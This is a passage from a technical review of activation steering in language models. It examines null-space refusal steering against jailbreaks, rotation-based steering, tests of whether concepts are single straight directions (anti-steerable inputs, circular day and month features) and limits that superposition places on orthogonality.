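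The proof is short and works for any M, but the result has an important advantage over the orthogonal decomposition because it needs no assumption about readout directions. If the edit is exactly zero, the later layers receive the same input as they would without it, so the output stays the same however they process that input.

The method does need a null space. Llama 3.1 8B has activations with 4,096 dimensions, and Sheng and colleagues sampled about 14,000 harmless prompts. If 4,096 of those activations are linearly independent, they span the whole space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. P and Δ are then zero, and the theorem describes a method that never steers any prompt, including jailbreaks.

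The plotted eigenvalues fall towards zero without reaching it, so the activations don't lie exactly in a smaller subspace. In practice, the method treats the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which covers about 2,460 directions for Llama. Ph is then not exactly zero for the sampled prompts, so the theorem's premise is false for the method as run. However, the average of ‖Ph‖² over the sample still equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the number of prompts. If M stretches vectors by at most a factor of m, the average squared length of the edit is at most α²m² times that average. A proposition stating this bound would be less striking than "the edit is zero", but it would apply to the actual method, and a reader could put numbers into it.

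The factor m matters because M has to produce a full refusal vector from whatever part of a malicious activation remains after the projection, and M could also magnify what remains of a harmless one. On harmless test prompts, the directions kept as "harmless" captured between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length of the activations, depending on the layer. The remaining 0.7% to 4.1% of the squared length corresponds to roughly 8% to 20% of the length.

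Even so, the method worked well in the experiments, which measured usefulness as the average score on four benchmarks: one for unnecessary refusals, one for following instructions and two for mathematics.

| Model | Usefulness, unsteered | Usefulness, AlphaSteer | Usefulness, refusal vector on every prompt | Jailbreaks blocked, unsteered | Jailbreaks blocked, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
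| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 | 48% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 | 21% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 | 25% | 98% |

This is good evidence for the method but not for the theorem, because the theorem concerns only the sampled prompts and the benchmarks contain different ones. To test generalisation further, Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the harmless sample. Scores on the two mathematics benchmarks hardly changed, except that Qwen's accuracy on one fell from 95% to 91%. With 100 questions per benchmark, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

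Sampling more prompts improves the method but shrinks the space in which the exact theorem applies. With 3,000 prompts, at least 1,096 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions are exactly orthogonal to every sampled activation, so the theorem applies there. But average usefulness drops from 67.3 to 52.9, because 3,000 prompts represent harmless requests less well than a larger sample does.

Using the null space still leaves a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which depends on the threshold for treating eigenvalues as zero. On Llama, treating 30% of them as zero gave a usefulness score of 67.3 and blocked 92% of jailbreaks. At 90%, the figures were 63.4 and 98%, and at 99% they were 42.1 and 99%.

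A later comparison was less favourable to AlphaSteer. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) compared how well it and their own method, which trains a classifier to set how strongly each token is steered, reduce toxic text. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by at most 5% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by at most 3%. Since these limits apply to every method, the toxicity figures are the ones to compare.

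| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means, scaled by the classifier | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

For the same permitted damage, AlphaSteer did better on one model and worse on the other two than adding the difference of means. The null-space constraint therefore gave no consistent advantage over a method with no guarantee.

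The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaSteer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who developed a competing method, trained on sets of only 32 sentences, whereas Sheng and colleagues used thousands of prompts. They acknowledge that their work targets small datasets, and they attribute AlphaSteer's weakness to overfitting, since Δ has millions of entries.

Yet the theorem should hold exactly on a small sample, because a few dozen activations produce at most a few dozen non-zero eigenvalues, so a 60% threshold discards only true zeros. AlphaSteer still raised the perplexity of Qwen 2.5 7B from 10.66 to 11.08, nearly 4%, on text outside the sample. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a zero edit for each token, because in this version each training activation is an average over the tokens of a sentence. Since Δ is linear, a zero edit for the average means only that the tokens' edits add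 up to zero, and each can still be large.

### Rotation within a plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate the activation within a fixed plane instead of adding a vector. They argue that this minimises interference with other features because it changes only two orthogonal directions. This is the same orthogonal decomposition, with a plane in place of u. They write that the plane should ideally be perpendicular to the directions of unrelated features, which would make the claim true. But they build the plane from the difference of means and the main direction in which that difference varies across layers, without checking that the plane is perpendicular to any other feature's direction.

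Rotation does have one advantage over adding a vector, because it keeps the activation's length fixed. Many current models rescale the activation to a standard length before each component uses it. In the earlier example, adding a vector moved the activation from (3, 4) to (5, 4) and left the height at 4. After rescaling to length one, however, the height falls from 0.8 to about 0.62, so the addition affects even a concept with its own orthogonal axis. A rotation leaves coordinates outside its plane the same even after rescaling.

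Vu and Nguyen found that benchmark scores mostly stayed stable at all angles of rotation, except that Qwen 2.5 3B scored lower between 160 and 280 degrees. When they rotated every activation, rather than only those that pointed towards refusal, both of their 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text. The Qwen model sometimes refused English prompts in Chinese. They attribute these failures to interference between features within the plane, which the choice of plane was supposed to minimise.

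### From pairs of words to an intervention

Park and colleagues avoid having to guess the readout directions by working at the very end of the model. There, each candidate word's score is λ·γ, the dot product of the context's final vector and the word's vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the word vectors is the readout direction for gender, at least for this pair. Other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", are assumed to give the same direction up to a positive factor. Two concepts are called causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

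Their Theorem 2.5 states that adding a vector v to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" while leaving the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, and likewise for every other separable concept. They call v the embedding representation of gender. Much of the theorem is already in the definition of v, which makes it the direction that changes gender and nothing separable from it. The definition considers pairs of contexts where the second makes a female word more likely, but every separable concept has the same probability in both once the gender is given. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" are meant to be such a pair. A vector v is the embedding representation if, for every such pair, the difference between the two context vectors is a positive multiple of v.

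Writing out the proof shows what is left for the theorem to add. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the vectors for such a pair of contexts. Given a male word, the odds of "roi" against "king" are the same in both contexts, so

(λ₁ − λ₀)·(γ(roi) − γ(king)) = 0

Because λ₁ − λ₀ is a multiple of v, v is orthogonal to the readout direction for language. Adding cv to a different context vector λ changes the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by c times the dot product of v and that readout direction, which is zero. The theorem thus extends the property from selected pairs of contexts to every context and every strength c. This inference earns a mark at step 3 because it depends on the scores being linear in λ. It would fail if further nonlinear layers came between the edit and the output.

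The result holds even if the readout directions for different concepts aren't orthogonal. Suppose the readout direction is (1, 0) for gender and (0.8, 0.6) for language. Adding (1, 0) would raise the log-odds for gender by 1 but also those for language by 0.8. Adding v = (0.6, −0.8) would raise the log-odds for gender by 0.6 and leave those for language unchanged. The two readout directions are u₁ and u₂ from the example of coordinates, without the third dimension, and v is parallel to what remains of u₁ after subtracting its projection onto u₂. So if later layers did measure the traits along u₁ and u₂, subtracting the projection would protect trait 2, while adding u₁ itself would not, even though it leaves trait 2's coordinate unchanged.

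Park and colleagues also prove a result that the definition of v doesn't contain. With enough separable concepts and a suitable inner product, which they estimate from the model's vocabulary, the direction shared by pairs of words determines v. An experimenter can then compute a steering vector from pairs like "king" and "queen" without using any prompts. This is useful because word pairs are easy to find, whereas it's hard to find pairs of prompts that change one concept while keeping the probabilities of all the others fixed, as the definition requires. The result might not hold for a real model, so it is worth testing.

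They tested it on Llama 2 7B, using contexts in which "king" was a plausible next word. Adding the vector computed for gender raised the odds of "queen" against "king", while the odds of "King" against "king", which differ only in capitalization, changed little. This supports the link between word pairs and interventions for these concepts. Testing more contexts would add little evidence. The edit applies to the final vector, so in every context the change in log-odds is the strength times the dot product of v with a difference between word vectors. Testing more word pairs would be more informative, since each new pair could show that v is not orthogonal to a concept it should leave alone.

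The theorem also has a narrower scope than "other behaviours are unchanged" suggests. It guarantees that the odds between two words that differ in one separable concept stay the same, but the total probability of French words, some of which have no English counterpart in the vocabulary, can still change. The theorem also covers only the next word, and once the model has written "queen" instead of "king", it continues from a different text. Most steering takes place in the middle of the model, where subtracting one word vector from another is not enough to obtain the readout directions. Im and Li, for example, added their vectors at layer 13.

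## Testing the assumption that a concept is one straight direction

Most of the propositions so far use a single steering vector v for each concept, whatever the prompt. Anyone who can record a model's activations can test this assumption without following the proof. If it is true, the activation differences between paired examples should point the same way, adding v should push nearly every input towards the behaviour, and the effect should grow steadily with the steering strength.

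### Measuring agreement, effect per input and dose

Let D be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and let v be the average of D over N pairs. The cosine agreement is the average over pairs of

(v·D) / (‖v‖‖D‖)

The agreement equals 1 if all the differences point the same way. For the two differences used earlier, (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the agreement is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Its square, 0.1, is also the fraction of the squared distance that the difference of means removed. These two quantities match whenever the differences have equal lengths. An author who proves that the difference of means is optimal could therefore report the agreement, so that readers know roughly how much of the squared distance the optimal vector removes on that data.

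Agreement is above zero even for a nonsense concept, because every D contributes to v. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, agreement is about 1/√N, or 0.06 for 250 pairs. The average cosine between the differences of separate pairs is easier to interpret because its baseline is zero.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a concept is curved, because the pairs may also differ in something else. For example, many steering datasets consist of multiple-choice questions where answer A shows the behaviour half the time and B shows it the other half. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to each difference, and the letter contributes (0, 3) when the answer with the behaviour is A and (0, −3) when it is B. The differences are then (1, 3) and (1, −3) again. The behaviour is one straight direction and averaging recovers it exactly, but the agreement is still only 0.32.

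To measure the effect on a single input, let m be the model's raw score for the answer with the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. The effect is

Δm = (m with steering) − (m without steering)

If later layers computed the behaviour as r·h and scored the answers accordingly, Δm would be α(r·v) for every input. A negative Δm means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on that input. A vector that only made the letter A more likely would help on half of the questions and hurt on the others, so a half is the natural baseline for the share of inputs with a negative Δm.

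The dose curve plots the average of m against the steering strength. Its slope is a convenient summary, but it can hide differences between inputs. If half of the inputs have a slope of 5 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average curve is a straight line with a slope of 2. The slope also doesn't show how steadily m changes unless the author reports how closely the points follow the line.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

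Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured effects on individual inputs. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and tested them at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They defined *steerability* as the slope of the best-fitting line when the effect is plotted against steering strength. For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between inputs, and they called inputs with negative slopes anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, about what a useless vector would produce.

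For behaviours that were hard to steer, the slopes often fell into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, so they didn't look like a constant effect plus noise. In some datasets, much of the variation depended on which letter or word stood for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so the vectors should have contained little information about the letter. The models were still easier to steer towards B on corrigibility and towards A on self-awareness. Better averaging can't fix this, because the problem lies in how later layers respond to the vector.

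Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 datasets with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They used 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also tried seven styles of training prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Across these styles, between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way.

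Vectors built for the same behaviour from different styles of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet worked about equally well. This fits the earlier point that many different vectors can increase the same behaviour. It also means that "the direction for corrigibility" is ambiguous until an author says how to compute it.

Anti-steering contradicts the earlier proposition about v₁, …, vₖ, in which adding αv₁ raises concept 1 by α for *every* activation, but it is compatible with theorems about a vector's average effect. Even the dataset where only 3% of inputs move the wrong way would be a counterexample to the proposition, though a mild one.

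### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger average effects, and fewer inputs were anti-steerable, on datasets with higher cosine agreement. The same was true of datasets where the two classes of activations were further apart along the steering vector, as measured by d′.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), reports statistically significant rank correlations for both measures. It also reports that, for most datasets, the average of 150 differences had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average of 500. A stable steering vector is poor evidence that the individual differences point the same way, because averaging can produce one even when they agree only weakly. If the differences had equal lengths and a cosine of only 0.2 with their true average, and the 150 were among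 the 500, the expected similarity would already be about 0.95.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

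‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behaviour. The table compares it with cosine agreement and two measures of the shape of the data. Manifold capacity is higher when the two classes remain separable after projection onto fewer random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the cloud of differences really occupies.

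| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | After removing differences between datasets | After removing differences between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Cosine agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Part of the top correlation may arise because both measures depend on the length of v. Steerability is the slope per multiple of v, and v is the difference of means, so a longer v gives a bigger push at the same multiple. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with the length of v. Braun found that the differences tended to be longer in datasets that were easier to steer. The share of anti-steerable inputs is a fairer outcome because, in a linear model, lengthening a vector doesn't change the sign of its effect.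 Agreement predicted that share too, so length probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus a few other features chosen at random, and measured how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. The closeness of the match had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, only −0.33 with the number of other active features, and practically zero with the largest overlap between features.

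The concept in this artificial data is straight by construction, so the experiment shows that noisy pairs can hide a straight direction. It can't show whether low scores in real models come from noise or from concepts that aren't straight. Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours, which are often represented nonlinearly. This may be right, but noisy pairs would produce the same correlations. A better test is to collect cleaner pairs, in which only the concept changes, and see whether agreement rises.

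### Assumptions that fail on other models

Much of this evidence comes from a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It didn't test difference-of-means vectors, but two of its three methods also edit activations. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for a task. A *task vector* replaces an activation with one from a prompt that contains worked examples. Both are supposed to make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in its prompt.

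The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which each method recovered at least 50%, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least half recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

These figures are generous, since Da Silva and colleagues took the best layer for each combination. The researchers also question the assumption behind function vectors that a few attention heads carry information about the task. On one task with Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads. The third method they examined, DoLa, compares the model's predictions at different layers instead of adding a vector. It relies on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually, but in the models they examined,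 correct and incorrect answers tended to become probable at the same layer.

A function vector can fail because it draws on the wrong attention heads, so none of this is direct evidence against straight directions. But it is a reason not to check an assumption on one model and then state the theorem for language models in general.

### Days and months on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that days of the week and months of the year lie in calendar order around circles in the activations of several models. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position.

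To find out whether models use the circle, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama answered 29 of 49 questions about days correctly and 143 of 144 about months. The intervention had three steps:

1. Fit a linear map from the activations on the word "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on to seven points on a circle.
2. Move an activation from its own day's point to another day's point.
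3. Replace everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the questions.

If the model uses the circle, moving "Monday" to the position for Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, such moves had almost as strong an effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the target day. Since step 3 removes any other information about the day at that point, this is strong evidence that the plane is sufficient. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

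The result is compatible with some versions of the linear representation hypothesis. As they point out, the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the feature is linear but not one-dimensional. The consequences for steering depend on the edit. A vector from Monday to Thursday presents no problem. But suppose someone wants a vector for "one day later" and pairs each text with a copy that mentions the next day. Both sets contain all seven days equally often, so the difference of means is zero. On the circle, each one-day step points about 51 degrees away from the last, and the seven steps sum to zero. The least-squares theorem still holds, but the optimal vector is zero.

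Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens between the two ends of such a vector. They fitted smooth curves through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for days, months, letters and ages. Then they replaced activations near the end of the model with 50 points along each curve, or along the straight line between the same two endpoints. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and at times unrelated words were more probable than any single day. This is unsurprising because the days lie on a circle, and the midpoint between two days that are three apart is less than a quarter of the radius from its centre.

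Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the activation curve correlate with distances between the model's output distributions. When the concept was age, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances. This is weaker evidence than the intervention because they also measured the output distances along a fitted curve, and distances along any two curves through the same ordered points tend to grow with the number of steps.

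### Seven points or a ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reply that the curve between the days might play no role in the model's computation. When they moved along it at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened, the change was smoother. This suggests that the smoothness comes partly from intervening so close to the output.

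Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that might occupy the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as though the circle measured continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases such as "notably dusty" moved the activation about as far. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Pushes of the same length outside the plane of the circle made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Prompts that were uncertain between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, still in line with one of the days, so they didn't fill the gaps either.

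Their experiment on ordinary web text is the most useful for judging steering theorems. They took passages that ended in a day of the week and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the passage shifted all seven activations together, so the circle moved across the plane roughly as a whole. For a given day, activations were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average. Subtracting the shift common to all seven days reduced this to 0.23, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. The difference between Monday and Tuesday is therefore fairly consistent across passages, which is close to the constant offset that Im and Li assume. In Gupta and colleagues' formula, steering from one day to another is exactly a difference of means.

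This favours ordinary addition for switching between two fixed values, and it counts against treating the days as a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues studied only days, which take seven discrete values. They leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way, and they note that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that the model normally produces a given activation.

### Structure that later layers don't use

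Finding a circle in a model's representations doesn't establish that the model calculates with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August's position half a turn around the circle.

The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt to another at layer 18, using the subspaces that carry the result in each task. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, with accuracy close to its usual level on such questions. Copying from a question about months into a sum made the model produce 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. The circle for the *answer* didn't appear until layers 22 to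 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

This result is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who changed which month or day the model received as input. But it means that finding a shape at one point in the model doesn't justify assuming in a theorem that later layers use it. The result also doesn't restore the single-direction assumption, because Feucht and colleagues found that the sum lies on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Moving activations around those circles changed the answers as predicted, though this required a push ten times the natural size.

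Curved features also occur outside calendar tasks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents character counts as positions on curves in a few dimensions, and attention heads twist these curves to estimate the distance to the edge. Interventions confirmed that these representations affect the decision. In the last step, however, a flat boundary separates "break the line" from "carry on". A theorem that assumes a linear boundary could therefore be accurate at this step but wrong a few layers earlier.

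*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a case where a straight edit reaches the right average but gives the wrong distribution. The aim was to move a model's predictions from a normal distribution centred on 300 to one centred on 500, with the same standard deviation of 100. Adding half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700 moved the centre to 500 but made the predictions much too spread out. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread about right. Measuring only the average prediction would have missed this difference in spread.

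### Values stored by size

A more radical departure from the single direction comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. In simplified form, the smallest networks store a sequence as

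h = s₁e(x₁) + s₂e(x₂) + s₃e(x₃) + …

where e(x) is a vector for token x and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ get rapidly smaller. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and only its size indicates its position. The network outputs the largest token, subtracts it, and then outputs the next.

To test this, they replaced token b at position j with token c by adding s_j(e(c) − e(b)), where they learned the vectors e and scales s_j for this purpose. They compared this with edits that assume a separate linear subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often the network produced the intended sequence after each kind of edit.

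| Size of the network's state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each neighbouring pair | Edit scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The near-zero figures in the top rows matter most, because the scaled edit's success alone wouldn't show that a network stores position by size. The edit also works in large networks that have linear subspaces. The result is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks *only* use linear representations. It is weak evidence about language models, since the task is artificial and the larger networks switched to linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that language models might face similar pressure because they store so many features in comparatively few dimensions.

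Even here, the successful edit adds a vector, and that vector is always the same for a given position, old token and new token. Results about additive edits between two known values can therefore still hold. Ablation works less well, because removing the direction e(b) removes b from every position at once.

### How far a straight approximation goes

Defenders of steering vectors can fairly reply that one direction works well for many features. Some of the datasets that Braun and colleagues tested had very few anti-steerable inputs. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2 and were surprised to find so few interpretable multidimensional features, though their method may have missed some.

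Any smooth curve is also nearly straight over a short enough range. On a circle of radius R, a straight step of length s along the tangent ends about s²/2R from the circle. A step of a tenth of the radius therefore ends 0.5% of the radius away, but a step as long as the distance between neighbouring days, about 0.9 of the radius, ends roughly a third of a radius away. Anyone who relies on this argument should estimate how sharply the feature curves and compare that with the steering strengths in the experiments. This comparison does not show whether the output responds in proportion to the step.

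Theorems about averages and covariances still hold despite all of these findings, because they assume nothing about the shape of a concept. Examples are the least-squares result of Im and Li, the equal-means result of Singh and colleagues, and the result of Gaintseva and colleagues that ablation removes covariance. But these theorems may be of little use when the concept isn't straight. Suppose activations with a behaviour lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in equal numbers, and activations without it lie at (0, 0). The two averages are equal and the covariance between the activations and the behaviour is already zero, so the best edit under all three theorems is no edit. A later layer can still detect the behaviour perfectly from the absolute value of the first coordinate.

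Sheng and colleagues' proof of an exact zero for sampled harmless prompts also holds whatever shape the features have. The theorem of Park and colleagues holds too, because the scores stay linear in the final vector even if the activations for the seven days of the week form a circle. Their theorem can apply to the contrast between "Monday" and "Tuesday", but each pair of days may need its own vector, and no single vector represents "the next day".

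Results about setting a coordinate to a chosen level, such as those of Ogasawara and colleagues, depend more on this assumption. The algebra still holds, but the level has to mean the same thing in every text. In the web passages, context moved the days by not much less than the gap between neighbouring days, so a fixed level could correspond to different days in different passages. Adding a difference avoids this problem because it preserves the shift from context.

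The theorem that an output quantity rises with steering strength in robot-control models requires the feature to be straight over the whole range of strengths. If the feature bends, the theorem can still hold for small strengths, and the paper should state how small.

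## Testing the assumption that concept directions are orthogonal

If every concept has a single direction, whether steering changes other behaviours depends on the angles between directions. Many papers assume that these are all right angles, which is impossible if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For related concepts, such as kindness and beauty, the assumption is often wrong by enough to change the model's answers.

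### Why there is no room for exact orthogonality

A guarantee about a single steering vector v requires v·r = 0 for the readout direction r of every *other* concept, but it doesn't require every pair of directions to be orthogonal, which is impossible for more than d directions in a d-dimensional space. A non-zero v that meets this requirement exists exactly when the other readout directions don't span the space. For example, suppose two other concepts have the readout directions (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) in the plane. A vector orthogonal to (0, 1) has the form (c, 0), and its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8c, which is zero only if c is zero. Every non-zero edit therefore changes the readout of at least one of these concepts. For the same reason, AlphaSteer's null space contains only the zero vector when the harmless activations span the space.

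More than d directions can still fail to span the space if they all lie in a smaller subspace, so one concept might keep a dimension to itself while the others share the rest. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a measure of this, the *capacity* of a feature:

‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. Capacity is 1 if wᵢ is orthogonal to every other direction, and it falls as the overlaps grow. The capacities of all features add up to at most d, so each feature with capacity 1 takes up a whole dimension. A theorem may assume that one concept's direction is orthogonal to all others, but the paper should then include some evidence that the model devotes a whole dimension to that concept.

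At the output, a language model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models have to fit more than 50,000 tokens into a few thousand dimensions at most, so these vectors can't all be orthogonal. We can't do the same count in the middle layers, where most steering takes place, because nobody has a complete list of the features there.

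### How networks store more features than dimensions

The standard demonstration of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The network's reconstruction is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a bias for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

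When only one feature is active, it produces false readings on features that overlap with it. The ReLU removes negative readings, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this would apply to real networks.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds how few dimensions n features can share when at most k are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. One fixed linear map must read every feature to within a given error. About k² log n dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. If no two feature directions have a cosine above μ in absolute value, the other active features change a reading by at most kμ. Random directions meet this condition with high probability once the number of dimensions is a large enough multiple of (log n)/μ². Setting μ to the permitted error divided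 by k then gives the upper bound, which is proportional to k² log n for a fixed error.

The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number active at once is much more limited. Both numbers also depend on what the layer computes from the features. In one case in *The Ball and the Box* (2026), where a layer computes whether several features are active together, the choice of a single bias determines whether it can handle n features or only the fourth root of n. A large theoretical capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model can tolerate a particular amount of interference.

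As with steering vectors, whether writing one feature into the activation disturbs the reading of another depends on the angle between the first feature's writing vector and the second's reading vector. Garg and colleagues show that the writing vectors can even be almost parallel to each other. For example, each feature can start with its own vector from a nearly orthogonal set c₁, c₂, …. Its writing vector adds a long vector a, shared by all features, and its reading vector adds a different long shared vector b, which is nearly orthogonal to a and to every c. Any two writing vectors then have a cosine close to 1, yet writing one feature barely disturbs the reading of another. This arrangement needs long vectors, because if the writing and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features' vectors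 must be nearly orthogonal.

### How much interference to expect

Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 1/√d, or about 0.016, but a steering vector overlaps with a great many features. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the unit readout directions of the other features, and let v be a steering vector of length one. The squared changes in all the readings add up to

(v·r₁)² + … + (v·rₙ)²

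If the readout directions are evenly spread, the terms average 1/d, so the sum is n/d for every v. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the sum is 24.4. The off-target changes then have a combined size of √24.4, or about 4.9, compared with an intended change of 1 if later layers read the target along v itself.

Arranging the features better than randomly would reduce their squared overlaps only slightly. Shi and colleagues review a bound showing that the squared overlaps among n unit directions add up to at least n(n − d)/d. The average per feature is therefore at least n/d − 1, or 23.4 in the example, compared with about 24.4 for random directions.

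Steering along one direction and reading along another doesn't get around the limit either. The effects form a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢ·vⱼ, the change in feature i caused by the steering vector for feature j. If each vector is scaled to change its own feature by exactly 1, the diagonal adds up to n. Since the matrix also has rank at most d, its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by n shows that each steering vector's squared effects on other features add up to at least n/d − 1 on average, the same as before. One steering vector can still do better than this if others do worse.

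### When later layers filter it out

The disturbance has a combined size of 4.9, compared with an intended change of 1, but it is spread over 100,000 features. Whether it affects behaviour depends partly on thresholds. Suppose that the other features start at zero and that later layers ignore any reading below 0.1. With random directions and a steering strength of 1, the typical disturbance is 0.016 and almost no features cross the threshold. At strength 2, about 70 features cross it. At strength 5, the typical disturbance is 0.078 and about 10,000 features cross it. A test at low strength can therefore miss most of the side effects that appear at higher strength.

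The signs of the errors also matter. If a later layer adds up the readings of 1,000 features, and each is off by 0.016 with a random sign, the total is off by about 0.5. If all the errors have the same sign, which could happen when the features are related and their directions cluster, the total is off by about 16.

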